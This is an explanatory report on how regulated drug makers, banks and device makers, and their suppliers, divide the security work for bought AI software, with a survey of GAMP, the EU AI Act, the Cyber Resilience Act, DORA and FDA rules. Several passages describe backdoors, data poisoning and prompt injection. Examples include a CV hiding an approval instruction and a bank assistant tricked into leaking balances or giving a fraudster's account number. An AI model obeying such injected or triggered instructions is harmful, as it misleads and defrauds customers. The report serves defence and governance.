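# Managing the Cybersecurity of AI-Enabled Software Supplied to Regulated Companies

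## Suppliers, regulated companies and what AI adds to software security

AI-enabled software contains at least one model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Drug manufacturers use such software to inspect products, banks to answer customers and hospitals to read scans. Many of them buy it from a supplier but still answer to a regulator for what it does. Attackers can target it in the same ways as ordinary software, and they can also corrupt the data a model relies on, alter the model or craft inputs that make it produce wrong results. Defending against these attacks requires both firms, because the supplier controls the model while the buyer controls its use and much of the data.

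The *regulated company* buys and uses the software, and answers to a sector regulator for the result. The *supplier* builds, hosts or maintains the software. The supplier often relies on a *sub-supplier*, such as the maker of a general-purpose model or the owner of the computers that run the model.

### Where the two terms come from

"Regulated company" and "supplier" are standard paired terms in pharmaceutical quality practice. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began closely examining the computers that ran drug production. In response, a small group of experts from British drug companies founded what became GAMP in 1991, as Wyn recounts in *Happy 30th Anniversary to the GAMP® Community of Practice!* (2021). GAMP originally stood for Good Automated Manufacturing Practice but is now only a name, a trademark of the International Society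 for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE). Its guidance extends to laboratories, clinical trials, distribution and medical devices, which the industry collectively calls GxP.

The group's first document, sent to members in March 1994, was a guide for suppliers. Suppliers could comment on such material but could not join the drug companies' meetings. In 1995 they got their own forum, with support from the UK medicines regulator. By 1998 the guidance had separate parts for users and suppliers, according to Stockton, Vuolo-Schuessler and Wakeham (2025) in *Celebrating 25 Years of GAMP® Americas*. ISPE's current general guide, GAMP 5, keeps that division, with one chapter on the regulated company's activities and another on the supplier's, which include assessing its own sub-suppliers.

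ISPE's *GAMP 5 Guide 2nd Edition* (2022) defines suppliers broadly, to include IT services inside the regulated company. The distinction is therefore between who does the work and who is accountable for it, and both may be in the same company. The guide encourages companies to use their suppliers' knowledge and documents where they can. Cloud computing has made this hard to avoid, because the software runs on other firms' premises. ECA Academy's *Review of GAMP®5 Second Edition* points out that validation (showing with records that a system is fit for its intended use) now depends more on evaluating suppliers and on service agreements.

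Regulators use nearly the same terms. Under the draft Annex 22 on AI from PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, the "regulated user" should review a model's documentation whether its own staff or a supplier provides the model.

The division between supplier and regulated company also fits banks and hospitals, although they do not work from GAMP. The European standards body ETSI divides responsibilities more finely, for all sectors. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy and maintain it; and data custodians, who control data permissions and integrity. One firm can hold several of these roles. A supplier is normally a developer and, if it runs the software for its customer, also a system operator. A regulated company is usually a system operator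 and a data custodian, and it becomes a developer if it adapts the model.

### The GAMP guide on AI

In July 2025, ISPE published the *ISPE GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* (ISPE, 2025), a 290-page companion to GAMP 5 that sells for $540 to members and $1,125 to non-members. It is industry guidance, not law. *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2025), written by the guide's three leads, describes its origin. By the summer of 2023, drug companies were asking the GAMP specialists many questions, including whether AI could be validated at all. Two of the recurring complaints directly concerned security: companies and suppliers lacked a common language and clear responsibilities, and new threats were exploiting the systems' dependence on data and the complexity of the models.

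In one of ISPE's public summaries, *New GAMP® Guide Provides Framework to Achieve High-Quality AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, Stockton, Staib and Heitmann write that the guide follows a system from concept to retirement and covers supplier assessment, data and model governance, testing (including robustness), monitoring with live data, changes and incidents. The list of topics has one line on cybersecurity, which mentions "adversarial attacks on data and models" but names no controls. Still, the list places such attacks within the quality system, alongside change management and incident handling, where a drug company already has staff, procedures and records.

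Stockton and Heitmann told O'Connell, in *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, that the guide's coverage ranges from rule-based systems to large language models, and that its cases include the visual inspection of finished drugs. It also covers dynamic systems, which keep learning during use and may deploy new model versions automatically. A *static model*, by contrast, keeps the same weights throughout its use.

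### Two examples

Two invented cases illustrate the rest of the subject. In the first, a drug manufacturer buys a static model that inspects 100,000 vials a day. Of these, 200 are defective, and 20 of them have cracks. The model rejects 196 of the defective vials (98%) and 499 of the 99,800 good ones (0.5%). It therefore rejects about 695 vials a day and misses 4 defective ones.

Most of the rejected vials are good, so the daily reject total could hide an attack. If an attacker got the model to pass every cracked vial while judging all the others as before, 20 cracked vials would go out and daily rejects would fall from about 695 to about 675. A supervisor who watched only the total could easily take that for an ordinary day.

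In the second case, a bank buys an assistant that reads customers' messages, looks up their files and replies. The supplier built the assistant on another firm's *hosted model*, which runs on that firm's computers and which the supplier accesses over a network. Each reply therefore depends on the bank, the supplier and the firm hosting the model, but the bank has a contract only with the supplier.

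### The parts of the product and its life

Security work on such a product has to cover more than the model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), count the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deployment, and the surrounding software, including any private data or tools within the model's reach. For the two examples the parts look like this:

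| Part | Vial inspector | Bank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Images of vials with the label "good" or "defective" | Text that the model's maker gathered, plus any examples from the supplier |
| Weights (the stored numbers that hold what the model learned) | Files on the manufacturer's computers | Files on the sub-supplier's computers |
| Code | Software for the camera, the model and the reject gate | Software that connects messages, files and model |
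| Settings | The score at which the system rejects a vial | Standing instructions to the model; permissions to open files |
| Looked-up documents | None | Customers' files |
| Inputs | Camera images | Customers' messages |
| Outputs | Pass or reject | Answers to customers |

The manufacturer has the weights in its possession but did not do the training. The bank does not even have the weights.

GAMP 5 divides a system's life into concept, project, operation and retirement. ETSI uses five phases for AI: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Either scheme works if the buyer also considers what happened to the model before the purchase. The maker of the bank's language model may have collected its training text years before the bank thought of an assistant, so an attack on that text could predate the contract. Stockton and Heitmann told O'Connell that a company may also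 retire a model but keep the system around it, because the model performs badly or something better has appeared.

### Six kinds of attack

*Data poisoning* means planting or changing data so that a model trained on it, or a system that looks it up, behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker could teach the vial model to pass cracked vials by adding pictures of them, labelled "good", to the training images. *Model tampering* means changing the weights, code or settings without authorisation after training, such as by replacing the weight files on the manufacturer's server. Either can leave a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*.

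Usage of these terms varies, so a buyer comparing suppliers' documents should check what each supplier means by them. Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for training data. Their nearest term for tampering is "model poisoning", which also covers interference with the training process.

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, without changing the model itself. Altered images have led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. On a vial line, the attacker would have to mark the glass or alter the images between the camera and the model, so evasion is probably a smaller concern there than in a system that accepts pictures from the public.

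*Prompt injection* is text in a language model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. An attacker could use the same trick on the bank's assistant through any message it reads, or through any document in a customer's file that came from outside the bank.

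The remaining two attacks take something out of the system. *Data extraction* uses the model's answers to obtain private information from its training data or, at the bank, from files the assistant can access. *Model theft* means copying a model, either by stealing the weight files or by sending the model many queries and working out its internals from the replies. The supplier loses its property, and the buyer is also at risk because knowing the weights helps an attacker design further attacks.

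### Why patching and access rights are necessary and not enough

Ordinary security still comes first. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of conventional software, and that attackers go for the weakest part, whether or not it is AI. An intruder with an administrator's password could replace the vial model, or change the score at which it rejects a vial, without knowing any machine learning. ETSI requires developers and operators to secure access to models, data, interfaces and training pipelines. It also requires developers to issue security patches, but only "where possible".

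Access rights keep out people who have no permission, but poisoned images can come from a laboratory that has permission to send them. An injected instruction can likewise come in a customer's message, through a channel that the bank has to keep open.

The model is the part that is hard to patch. A conventional inspection program might contain a line that rejects any vial with a dark streak above a certain length. A reviewer can read that line, notice if someone has added an exception, delete it and ship the corrected program. The vial model instead turns the image into numbers and computes a score from them through many layers of weighted sums and simple functions. No single weight stands for "crack", and an attacker's exception would also be encoded in the weights, with no line for a reviewer to read and delete.

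*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) makes this contrast for large language models. People design code for others to read and edit, but a reader cannot clearly trace a model's behaviour to its weights. Finding a fault also does not show how to repair it. Cheaper methods, such as further training to make a model forget or refuse something, do not hold up reliably, and a robust fix would probably require retraining the model. The vial supplier may be able to afford that for a small model, but the bank's supplier cannot retrain a language model that belongs to someone else.

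More openness would help less than one might expect. Zingg and colleagues find that even when a developer publishes the weights, the training data and the whole training procedure, users cannot in practice confirm that the data produced the weights, because training runs do not repeat exactly and cost too much to redo. Like other users of closed models, the bank can only test its model from outside, by studying its answers, running benchmarks or checking for signs that the host has substituted a different model.

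Prompt injection presents the same difficulty. It is named after SQL injection, which was a problem for websites for years because attackers could type database commands into web forms and the database would run them. Programmers fixed that by writing queries in a way that keeps data and commands separate. David C argues that a language model can't make this separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. The flaw may therefore never go away completely. David C advises using conventional software that the model cannot override to limit what the model can do when an injection succeeds, and looking for a different use case if the remaining risk is too high. For the bank, this means that code, rather than the assistant, should determine which customer's file the assistant can open.

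Conventional software is not always fixable. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors with no general patch, and to the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. Engineers manage both by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and adding further layers of defence. Such problems are more common in AI models. Many of their best-known weaknesses have no known fix, and more than a decade of research on evasion of image classifiers has brought little progress.

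Companies also have less information about known flaws in AI. Conventional patching relies on shared catalogues and severity scores, chiefly CVE, CWE and CVSS, but AI has no widely accepted equivalent for classifying its weaknesses, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A manufacturer that checks its installed software against such lists every week could install every patch and still not learn of a backdoor in its vial model. It has to rely on the supplier for much of this information. ETSI requires developers to tell the system operator about any threat they find but cannot resolve, so that the operator can plan for it, and requires the operator to inform users.

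## What the rules require of each party

ETSI's requirements are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Binding duties come from sector laws and, in the EU, from two general laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Medicines and banking rules put nearly all the security work on the buyer, while medical device rules put most of it on the supplier. The AI Act binds both parties, but its security requirements for "high-risk" systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. So far, only the makers of the most capable general-purpose models have security duties under the Act.

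### Medicines

European drug manufacturers must follow the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors check compliance at the plant. Annex 11 to the guidelines covers computerised systems. It requires formal agreements with suppliers, and security controls that match how critical the system is. The current version dates from 2011 and, according to European Pharmaceutical Review, was not written with machine learning in mind. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a stricter Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI, which inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had drafted with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S).

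The draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Manufacturers may use only static, deterministic models in these applications. A deterministic model always produces the same output from the same input. The draft rules out generative AI and large language models for critical applications, but manufacturers may use them in non-critical applications if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs suit the purpose.

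The vial inspector meets both conditions, since its weights stay fixed and the same image always gets the same score. This helps with security because any change in the weights is a sign of tampering or a mistake, and the manufacturer can rerun old images to check that the results match. But a model with a backdoor can also be static and deterministic, and it will consistently pass cracked vials that carry the trigger.

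Clause 2.2 of the draft requires the manufacturer to hold and review the model's documentation, whoever built the model. The draft describes in detail what the records on intended use, acceptance criteria and test data should contain, but gives much less detail on training data. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* lists the quality of training data among the annex's main concerns, yet the draft has no section on it. A manufacturer could therefore check everything the draft specifies and still not know the source of the supplier's training images, where an attacker would have planted the mislabelled ones.

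Under the draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a manufacturer that relies on a supplier's testing or operation of a system "remains fully responsible" for it. Depending on the risk, the manufacturer must audit the supplier or assess it thoroughly. The manufacturer must also be able to produce and explain the supplier's documents at its own site, and check that the supplier's test records cover the version it installed. The draft also lists terms for the contract with the supplier, including how the two will communicate about security.

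Its section on security is long but conventional. Manufacturers must keep up with new threats, divide their networks, install patches promptly and hire ethical hackers to test critical systems that face the internet. These measures would protect the server that holds the vial model, but none of them deals with the model itself. The clause on patching concerns operating systems and platforms.

In *Good manufacturing practice*, written for a workshop scheduled for 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked experts whether Annex 22 needs its own wording on tampering and unauthorised access or whether Annex 11 is enough. It also asked how manufacturers could continue to audit suppliers and track their changes when the AI is delivered through the cloud.

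The workshop's main subject was language models. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*, the consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and many commenters opposed a flat ban on particular technologies, preferring a rule based on how critical the use is. EMA is now considering whether safeguards around a generative model could make it acceptable for critical work. If it decides that they can, manufacturers will face prompt injection in systems that the 2025 draft would have kept free of it.

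Neither annex is final. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of sending both texts to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* described both as works in progress. Until the Commission publishes them, the 2011 annex applies and the vial manufacturer has no GMP rule specifically on AI. Buying a model that fails the drafts would still be unwise, because an inspection line bought now will probably be running when the new rules arrive.

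### The EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between a *provider*, which develops an AI system or has one developed and markets it under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. In an ordinary purchase, the supplier is the provider and the regulated company is the deployer. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those for uses the Act lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and those that form part of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices.

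Neither of the two running examples is likely to qualify as high-risk. EU medicines law is not among the product laws that make a system high-risk, and answering bank customers' questions is not a listed use. Software that reads hospital scans probably would qualify.

Article 15 contains the security requirement. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks:

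- data poisoning, here of training data only;
- model poisoning, which in the Act means manipulating pre-trained components used in training;
- evasion, for which the Act also uses the term "adversarial examples";
- confidentiality attacks, which would include data extraction and model theft.

Article 15 also mentions "model flaws" without defining them. It does not mention prompt injection, but the general duty to resist outside manipulation is wide enough to cover it. That duty also covers someone replacing the weights after delivery, which falls outside the Act's use of "model poisoning". Article 15 does not prescribe particular controls or set a threshold for compliance, so two suppliers could both say that they comply after doing very different amounts of work.

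Providers must also write technical documentation, monitor the system after sale and give deployers instructions. In the instructions, the provider must state the level of cybersecurity it tested and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow these instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Where the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and representative. This division is sensible, but the deployer's part depends on the provider's instructions. If the provider does not disclose that altered images can easily fool the model, the hospital will have no instructions for dealing with that weakness.

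#### When the buyer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 a buyer takes over the provider's duties if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose, according to the definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. A hospital that retrains an AI system that reads scans on its own images could be making a substantial modification.

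The bank could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model. Suppose a manager asks the assistant, which already reads customers' files, to judge who should get a loan. The assistant is now assessing creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. Once the rules apply, the bank must show that the system resists poisoning and evasion attacks, even though the model's weights are on another firm's computers.

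If the bank turns the assistant into a high-risk system, the original supplier normally has to cooperate and provide information and technical access. The supplier does not have to hand over documentation if it had clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier will put that restriction in its terms, so the bank should check for it before expanding the assistant's use.

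Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models.

#### Dates and the missing standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The earlier date applies to a credit-scoring system, and the later one to a scan reader sold as a medical device.

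The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Parliament settled its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026), so some accounts say that the EU adopted the regulation in June. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every addition and deletion, and a company can use it to check the current wording.

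Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the postponement did not affect the makers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, these makers have had to tell firms that build on a new model about its capabilities and limits. Makers of the most capable models must also protect the models and the computers they run on. In the bank example, the sub-supplier may therefore have a cybersecurity duty under the AI Act today, while the supplier that built the assistant does not.

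Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement once the EU has listed that standard in the Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18282 for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the "pr" marks it as a draft, which creates no such presumption. The draft can help a supplier prepare, but a buyer that receives a certificate of conformity with it should ask which version the supplier used and treat the certificate as evidence of effort rather than of legal compliance. ETSI's baseline requirements create no presumption either.

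### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act puts its main duties on the manufacturer of a "product with digital elements", which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must also check third-party components, list the product's software components and provide security updates for a support period, which is normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

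The vial inspector is software installed at the plant, so its supplier will normally be a manufacturer under the Act. The bank's assistant may or may not be covered, depending on how its supplier packages it. The Act covers remote computing that a product needs in order to work, such as the server behind an app, but not every service that a customer reaches through a website. Medical devices under the EU's device regulations are exempt.

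Under the recitals of the 2026 regulation, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the supplier's declaration of conformity covers them. This saves the supplier from proving the same thing twice. The buyer should still read the declaration, because it may cover the code thoroughly but the model weights only briefly.

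The law requires suppliers to deal with vulnerabilities without delay. This duty is also easier to meet for code than for model weights, because retraining may be the only reliable way to correct a flaw in the vial model. The manufacturer would then have to test the retrained model before using it.

### Banking

Banking rules in the EU, the US and the UK don't allow a bank to hand its responsibility to a supplier. They treat an AI assistant as an outside service, a model or both, and rarely deal specifically with attacks on models.

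In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, its definition of resilience includes the capabilities needed to secure the systems a firm uses, whether the firm has those capabilities itself or gets them through a supplier. Under Article 28, the bank remains fully responsible at all times. The bank must keep a register of its technology suppliers, assess a supplier before signing and include certain terms in the contract. For a service that supports a critical or important function, it must also consider the risks from subcontractors, such as the firm hosting the assistant's model.

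DORA also lets European supervisors oversee some suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19 "critical" ones, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. If the bank's sub-supplier runs its model on one of those clouds, the supervisors can examine the cloud company, but that examination does not cover how another company trained the model.

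The US has no equivalent single law. In June 2023, the three main federal banking agencies issued joint guidance on third-party relationships, under which using a supplier does not diminish a bank's responsibility to operate safely and legally. The guidance covers AI suppliers but sets no special rules for them. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published guidance on model risk, in which they told banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build. The two agencies acknowledged that a bank might not get to see a supplier's code and suggested relying more on tests that don't require it, such as varying the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models.

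UK regulators have mostly relied on existing rules too. The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on outsourcing and third-party risk, in effect since March 2022, leaves the firm and its board accountable for what suppliers do. Its principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, cover bought models but formally apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Since January 2025, UK regulators have also had rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system.

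In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines specifically on AI. Under them, financial firms would identify all their AI, including AI from third parties, assess its risks and control it throughout its life. The guidelines would apply to generative AI and AI agents as well as to older kinds of model. They were proposed for consultation, so the proposal itself created no duties.

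### Medical devices

Under US medical device law, the supplier is the regulated company. It must satisfy the FDA to sell an AI scan reader, but a hospital needs no FDA permission to use one. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities, provide patches, and list the device's software components.

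The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, which the agency expanded in June 2025 to cover section 524B, explains what evidence the agency expects in an application. The evidence includes an analysis of how an attacker might get in, the results of security tests, and the information users need to run the device safely. The recommendations are not binding, but a maker that does not follow them has to persuade the FDA another way.

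A separate draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI-enabled devices. It lists data poisoning, model evasion, data leakage and model theft among the threats a maker should address. It also lists performance drift, in which a model gets worse as its input data change, because an attacker could cause it deliberately. This draft is more explicit about AI-specific attacks than either of the European GMP drafts.

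US privacy law requires hospitals to assess the risks to electronic patient data, including data in software they buy. The law also applies directly to suppliers that handle the data for them. Hospitals also control who can log in to the scan reader and which other machines are on the same network.

### Who should be responsible

Medicines and banking regulators hold the buyer responsible mainly because it decides what the software will do and knows what harm a mistake would cause, and because they already have the power to inspect it. Many suppliers are in other countries or hold no licence that a regulator could withdraw. If responsibility passed to suppliers along with the work, each firm could blame the next one down the supply chain. *Draft Annex 11 Section 7*, a commentary on the GMP draft, goes further and argues that the distinction between internal and external systems now matters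 little for compliance.

Critics reply that making a bank "fully responsible" burdens a party that can neither see inside the model nor change it. A small bank may not be able to get a large model maker to accept an audit, and even a willing maker could not prove that its published training data produced the weights. They say the rule therefore mainly produces questionnaires. ISPE's *Submission of comments on Annex 11 Computerised Systems* similarly objects to making drug companies specify a system's functions. It proposes that they define the business process instead, since that is the part they know best.

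The strength of each argument depends on how the bank's assistant fails. If a customer hides an instruction in a message and the assistant replies with another customer's balance, the regulators are right, because the bank could have prevented this without seeing the weights. It could have required ordinary code to limit each conversation to one customer's files, or refused to buy an assistant that lacked such a limit.

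Suppose that someone poisoned the model's training text years before the sale, so that a rare phrase makes the assistant give customers a fraudster's account number for payments. The critics are right about the cause, since the bank could not have found the text or removed the backdoor, and its tests would probably not have included the phrase. But the bank could still have limited the damage by having conventional software supply all account numbers from a fixed list.

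The bank's position is weakest if the host replaces the model overnight and the new version follows hidden instructions that the old one ignored. The bank has no contract with the host, and the supplier may not have known about the change. Making the bank responsible for such a change gives it a reason to demand advance notice from its supplier, but doesn't give the supplier a way to get that notice from the host.

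A buyer can sometimes catch a bad model from its outputs alone. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of production problems. Every rating looked reasonable to the staff who approved it. The company noticed that one packaging site never received a "high" only when it compared several months of ratings by site. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile". The company had built this tool itself, but a buyer could have made the same comparison. The method worked because the error affected a whole site for months, so it would not reveal a backdoor that acts once a year.

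The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because the bank can remain answerable to its customers and its regulator while the law also requires the firm that holds the model's weights to protect those weights. Device law imposes that duty for the scan reader, and the Cyber Resilience Act will impose it for the vial inspector. The bank's assistant is less clearly covered. It is probably not high-risk, it may not be a "product", and its supplier is unlikely to be large enough for direct oversight under DORA. The supplier may have general cybersecurity duties, but it owes the bank little for the model's security beyond what the contract says. The critics are right that this is a gap, but excusing the bank would not close it, because the customer would then have nobody within the banking regulator's reach to answer for the loss.

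### Duties and dates

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Duty | Party | Source | Date or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have formal agreements with suppliers; match security to how critical the system is | Drug manufacturer | EU GMP Annex 11 (2011) | In force |
| Remain fully responsible for outsourced work; assess the supplier | Drug manufacturer | Draft Annex 11, clauses 2.6, 7.1 and 7.2 | Draft |
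| Hold and review the model's documentation | Drug manufacturer | Draft Annex 22, clause 2.2 | Draft |
| Protect a high-risk system against poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks | Supplier, as provider | AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 if embedded in a product |
| Follow instructions, oversee the system, keep logs | Buyer, as deployer | AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates |
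| Take on the provider's duties after rebranding, substantial modification or a new high-risk purpose | Buyer | AI Act, Article 25 | Same dates |
| Agree in writing on information and technical access | Provider and its component suppliers | AI Act, Article 25 | Same dates |
| Inform firms that build on a general-purpose model; secure the most capable models | Model maker, often a sub-supplier | AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Since 2 August 2025; later for some older models |
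| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Supplier, as manufacturer | Cyber Resilience Act | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Design securely, list components, provide updates | Supplier, as manufacturer | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 |
| Remain fully responsible; assess and register technology suppliers | EU financial firm | DORA, Article 28 | Since 17 January 2025 |
| Manage the risks of third-party services | US bank | Joint agency guidance | Issued June 2023 |
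| Remain accountable for outsourced services | UK bank | Prudential Regulation Authority statement | Since March 2022 |
| Identify, assess and control AI, including third-party AI | Singapore financial firm | Monetary Authority of Singapore guidelines | Proposed November 2025 |
| Plan for vulnerabilities, provide patches, list components | Device maker | US device law, section 524B | Since March 2023 |
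| Address attacks specific to AI in the application | Device maker | FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft of January 2025 |

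## Dividing the security work and writing the contract

Given these gaps and late start dates, the bank and the vial manufacturer both depend on their contracts for much of the security work. To write a useful contract, the buyer and supplier first have to agree on what could go wrong and which of them will deal with it. They can do this in a joint assessment that assigns every task to a named party.

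### Assessing the threats together

The assessment starts with a list of assets: the data, weights, code, settings and other parts of the product, plus the people and connections around them. ETSI requires developers, system operators and data custodians each to keep such an inventory, including how the assets connect. The firms should compare their lists, because each firm tends to list only its own part of the system. For example, the vial supplier's list might end with the delivered weight files, and the manufacturer's might begin with the server. Both would then omit the remote connection that the supplier's engineer uses to service the server, and that an attacker could also use.

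Next, the firms identify how someone could attack each asset at every stage of its life. An attacker could alter the vial model's weights on the supplier's training computers, swap the files during delivery, change them at the plant or install a fake update. After the model is retired, someone could recover the weights from a discarded disk.

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which agencies from seven other countries co-signed, is useful at this stage because it pairs most risks with a question for the supplier, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" It covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. It also includes threats that a team thinking only about wrong answers could miss, such as ordinary malicious code that is hidden in a saved model file and runs when someone loads the file. In November, NIST (2026) published a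 draft taxonomy that concentrates on attacks against AI agents, which are assistants that act on their own, and sorts those attacks partly by life-cycle stage.

The firms then rate each threat. Drug companies already use a GAMP 5 method for this. It combines the severity of the harm with its probability, then adjusts for how likely someone is to detect the problem in time. The buyer should rate severity, since the supplier knows how often the model errs but not how a cracked vial could harm a patient. The supplier usually knows more about how an attacker could get in and whether anyone would notice.

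Probability is the hardest part, because a plant has failure records for its pumps but probably none for attacks on its models. It is more practical to ask who has the access and skill to carry out the attack. An attacker would need an administrator's account at the plant to swap the vial model's weights, but might only need a job at the labelling contractor to mislabel training images.

Both attacks could send cracked vials to patients, so they are equally severe, but a swapped model is much easier to detect. Suppose a swapped model passes all 20 cracked vials the line produces each day. If the manufacturer compares the weight files with the supplier's originals once a week, up to 140 cracked vials could go out before anyone notices. A daily comparison reduces that to 20. Neither comparison would reveal a backdoor created by mislabelled images, because the files would match the supplier's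 originals. The mislabelling threat should therefore be rated higher, and the control for it has to be at the supplier.

Harm to records needs its own rating, because an attacker who alters the inspection log may not hurt anyone immediately but may leave the manufacturer unable to show which version of the model inspected which batch. The manufacturer might then have to withdraw good medicine.

Removing a function is often less work than securing it. ETSI tells developers to manage the risk from functions that a product doesn't need, such as a model's ability to handle images in a system that uses only text. If the bank's assistant needs only text, the supplier can switch off image uploads so that nobody has to check images for hidden instructions.

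Finally, the firms write down who performs each control, who supplies the evidence and who checks it. The party that holds the asset should normally perform the control, and someone else should check it. Listing any of these roles as "shared" is a poor choice, because each firm can then assume that the other is doing the work.

### How hosting changes the division

When the vial model runs at the plant, the manufacturer decides who can log in, keeps the backups and can inspect the weight files. After delivery, the supplier mostly just provides fixes and new versions. The supplier will not learn of an attack at the plant unless the manufacturer reports it.

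If the supplier hosted the model and the camera sent images over a network, the supplier would take over security for the weights, the server and most of the logs. The manufacturer would remain responsible for the camera, the reject gate and its own staff's accounts. It could no longer inspect the files, so it would need the supplier to report which model version was used on each batch and who had access to the server. An attacker could also stop the line by cutting the connection, which would be a new threat to the manufacturer.

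The bank's supplier controls the standing instructions and the surrounding code but not the model, and it can stay on one version only if the host offers fixed versions. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, lists hosted models among the "grey zones" where control and accountability are unclear. The host remains responsible for protecting the weights, and the bank receives any evidence of that protection second-hand.

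A buyer can also choose to take on more of the security work. AI News gives the example of a financial firm that adapts an open model to detect fraud. Such a firm can inspect the weights, but it also has to protect the training data and test the adapted model.

### The division for the two examples

The table shows a workable division for the vial inspector, installed at the plant, and the bank's assistant, built on a hosted model.

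| System | Control | Who performs it | Evidence, and who supplies it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vial inspector | Check the sources and labels of training images | Supplier | Source list and results of a second review of labels, from the supplier | Manufacturer's quality unit |
| Vial inspector | Protect the weights until delivery | Supplier | Codes for verifying the files, sent separately by the supplier | Manufacturer's IT staff, at installation |
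| Vial inspector | Protect the server and the reject score | Manufacturer's IT staff | Access list and change log, from IT | Manufacturer's quality unit |
| Vial inspector | Test the model on the plant's own vials | Manufacturer, with the supplier's help | Test report from the manufacturer; earlier results from the supplier | Manufacturer's quality unit |
| Vial inspector | Prepare new versions | Supplier | Description of the change and test results, from the supplier | Manufacturer, before installation |
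| Bank assistant | Decide which files and tools the assistant may use | Bank | Approved list, from the bank | Supplier, against the live settings |
| Bank assistant | Limit each conversation to one customer's files | Supplier, in ordinary code | Design and test results, from the supplier | Bank's security team, by trying to break it |
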